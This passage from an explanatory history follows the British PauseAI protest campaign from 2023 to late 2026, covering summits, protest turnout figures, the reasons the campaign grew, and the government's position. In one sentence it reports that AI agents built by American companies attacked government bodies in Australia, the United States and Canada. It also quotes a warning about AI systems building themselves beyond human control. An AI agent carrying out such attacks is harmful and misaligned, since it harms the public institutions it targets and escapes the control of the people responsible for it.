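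Polyanskiy also said that Russia opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI". PauseAI was proposing such a body, an international agency with the power to approve or refuse training runs. The Security Council looked attractive to people who wanted quick action because it can pass resolutions that bind every UN member. But Russia's opposition was a serious obstacle, because it is one of the five permanent members that can each veto those resolutions.

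Samoylov called the meeting "a great start" in the next newsletter and repeated the demand for a moratorium. PauseAI's next protest was on 11 August in The Hague.

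## What followed, October 2023 to December 2026

No government has adopted the pause that the protesters asked for in 2023, and developers have trained many models more powerful than GPT-4, the limit the protesters wanted. But the campaign grew, and its largest London march, in November 2026, drew between several hundred and 1,000 people.

### The AI Safety Summit

PauseAI called another London protest for Saturday 21 October 2023, in Parliament Square Gardens, to demand a global moratorium before the AI Safety Summit. The organisers promised their "biggest protest yet", according to Foot's *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (2023), which was written the day before and so gives no turnout figure.

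Alistair Stewart said that his worries had grown since the spring, but that he was "slightly more optimistic about the politicians". He thought the British government was taking AI seriously compared with others, but that protesters had to keep saying it was not doing enough. He now also feared a "totalitarian dystopia" in which AI made surveillance easy for governments. That fear is in slight tension with PauseAI's own plans to enforce a pause, although inspecting data centres is very different from watching citizens.

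The summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park, north-west of London, and PauseAI protested there the same day. In its notice, PauseAI (2023) praised Britain for "acknowledging virtually every risk from AI" and for investing £100 million in AI safety. That sum was the taskforce's original budget, and describing it as an investment in AI safety was generous. The protesters wanted an immediate and indefinite pause. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had already called a pause "premature" and said he did not expect "hard controls".

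Joep Meindertsma was glad that Britain was leading on AI safety but thought its response lacked "the level of urgency that it deserves". He cited forecasters who expected human-level AI in 2026. The predicted date on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from 2047 to 2026 in 18 months, and a forecast that shifts so far so quickly is poor evidence for any particular year. He was right about the urgency, though. Three years later, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) described AI models as advancing "much faster than anyone expected".

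At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. They did not agree to a pause or to any binding limit on training. A smaller group of governments and companies also agreed that governments should help to test new models before release, but this too was voluntary. Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, to do this testing.

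### Turnout in London

PauseAI timed its next London protests to coincide with later AI summits. On 13 May 2024, a week before the second summit, in Seoul, "20 or so" people protested outside the science and technology department, according to TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024). Gideon Futerman, who had protested against Sam Altman at UCL a year earlier, gave a speech. Around 20 people also protested in Parliament Square in February 2025, just before a summit in Paris, according to Jones's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*.

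Foot wrote in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that the organisers expected more than 100 people when they returned to Google DeepMind on 30 June 2025. Afterwards PauseAI called it the campaign's biggest protest yet but gave no number. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a later march, put the June turnout at "just a few dozen", and an online commenter put it nearer 75. Either figure would be well above the 20 at the two previous protests.

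The Islington Tribune reported that the protesters staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's office. They accused Google of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the test reports it had promised at the Seoul summit. Their ultimate goal was still a moratorium, but for now they demanded only that Google keep its promises and publish such reports on time, which a company could grant far more easily than a pause. That August, more than 60 British politicians signed an open letter from the campaign on the same subject. A few months later, Google gave the AI Security Institute early access to its next major model, though no evidence shows that the letter prompted this.

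On 28 February 2026, protesters marched past the King's Cross offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers, and Transformer estimated 300 at the peak. PauseAI had organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on the harms AI is already causing and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Pull the Plug put the total for the day at 500, including people who came only to the discussion afterwards. The organisers thought the two groups had turned out in about equal numbers, so PauseAI's share of the march was perhaps 150.

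The next protest was at the gates of Downing Street in September 2026. Foot dated it to a Tuesday, which would be the 15th, but IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) gave Wednesday the 16th. Foot had photographs of the protest and quoted Joseph Miller speaking there, so his date is probably right, unless campaigners came on both days.

On 21 November, PauseAI UK led a march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported "hundreds" of marchers (*İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*). The Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS reported nearly 1,000 (*Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*), and Mills (2026) reported around 1,000 in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Neither CiudadCCS nor Mills said who had counted the marchers, and both may have relied on the organisers.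 The reports are compatible if the true number was in the high hundreds.

| Date | Place | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Science and technology department | About 20 | TIME |
| 9 February 2025 | Parliament Square | About 20 | Jones |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, with Pull the Plug | About 300 | Transformer, PauseAI |
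| 15 or 16 September 2026 | Downing Street | Not known | Foot, IBTimes UK |
| 21 November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street | Hundreds to about 1,000 | Anadolu Ajansı, CiudadCCS, Mills |

### Why the protests grew

In September 2026, Miller told Foot that the campaign had grown "pretty steadily over the last three years", along an exponential curve like that of AI. Then, he said, "suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

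The news about AI had changed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by American companies had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. In 2023, Meindertsma had feared hacking by AI most, although he had expected it within months. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days.

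Growth before September was less steady than Miller remembered. The February 2025 protest was no bigger than the one in May 2024, though he said in February 2026 that every protest was bigger than the last. Turnout rose sharply only after the February 2025 protest, partly because of the alliance with Pull the Plug. Many of the people Transformer met on the joint march were worried about water use, data centres or the theft of artists' work, and did not necessarily want what PauseAI wanted.

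The September surge is also hard to see in the number of marchers. If PauseAI brought 150 people in February 2026, its turnout had grown more than sevenfold in a year. At the same rate it would have reached roughly 600 by late November, which is within the reported range. This suggests that a march of this size was possible without a sudden change in public opinion, though a calculation from two rough counts proves little, and the campaign might not have kept up that pace without the alarming news.

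The sign-ups are much better evidence of a surge, and the incidents and warnings are the obvious cause, since no organiser's work changes that much in a week. But signing up takes little effort. Even if all of the roughly 1,000 marchers in November had been recent recruits, they would have made up at most one in twenty of those who signed up. Organising probably mattered most at this point, because PauseAI UK already had a name, volunteers and a simple demand when frightened people looked for something to join.

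Other groups benefited too. Pull the Plug and the climate movement Extinction Rebellion held their own march in central London on 5 December, and Mills reported that hundreds took part.

### The precedent of genetically modified crops

Some campaigners cite the European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s as evidence that a movement can stop a technology. Public opposition led several member governments to block approvals, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. As with AI in 2026, outside events helped the protesters. The "mad cow" disease crisis had recently damaged trust in official assurances about food.

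The comparison is encouraging for PauseAI in one respect, because Europe acted without waiting for the United States, where farmers kept planting GM crops. But European governments could already legally refuse approval, and shoppers could pressure supermarkets. Neither is true of training an AI model. A country that kept GM crops out of its fields and shops also got most of the protection it wanted, whereas a British pause would not protect Britain from a dangerous system trained in California. And one success, chosen because it succeeded, cannot show how often such protests work.

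### The government's position in late 2026

Andy Burnham's Labour government opposes a British law to slow the development of advanced AI, and has not called for a global pause. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. The campaign group ControlAI published their letter. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

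The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. Breese cited a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". Developers who train on unlicensed material risk a civil lawsuit, but the law does not forbid them to train. A shortage of data centres is not a ban either, since more could be built.

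Burnham himself sounded much more worried. On 30 November he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build themselves without human control, much as Barten and Meindertsma had in 2023. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out:

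- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these limits how powerful a system may become. The first is close to the "pause button" that China's ambassador wanted in July 2023. It could become a reason to pause if developers had to show, before training a larger model, that they could step in, but Burnham did not propose that. The government also wants international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

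A Conservative MP, David Reed, asked the Foreign Office whether it had talked to Washington about proposals to let the American government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI. In its answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), the Foreign Office referred to regular talks, the four guardrails and the G20, but neither supported nor rejected a halt.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was blunter about domestic law, telling the BBC on 6 December that it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He feared that companies would respond by withholding their most advanced models from Britain, and he opposed even a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He said no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any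 one country could*).

This is a good argument against a British pause, and PauseAI had made a version of it outside the Foreign Office in July 2023, but it is weaker against compulsory testing. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, answered that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and a company might accept a safety test to keep its British customers. But officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if the government created a new regulator. If they were right, the voluntary testing that began at Bletchley had given the companies leverage over the government, because it could not demand much from them without risking the access it already had.

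Reynolds's argument does not count against a global pause. Jaan Tallinn, the Anthropic investor whom PauseAI had quoted in May 2023, said on the same programme that AI training should pause.
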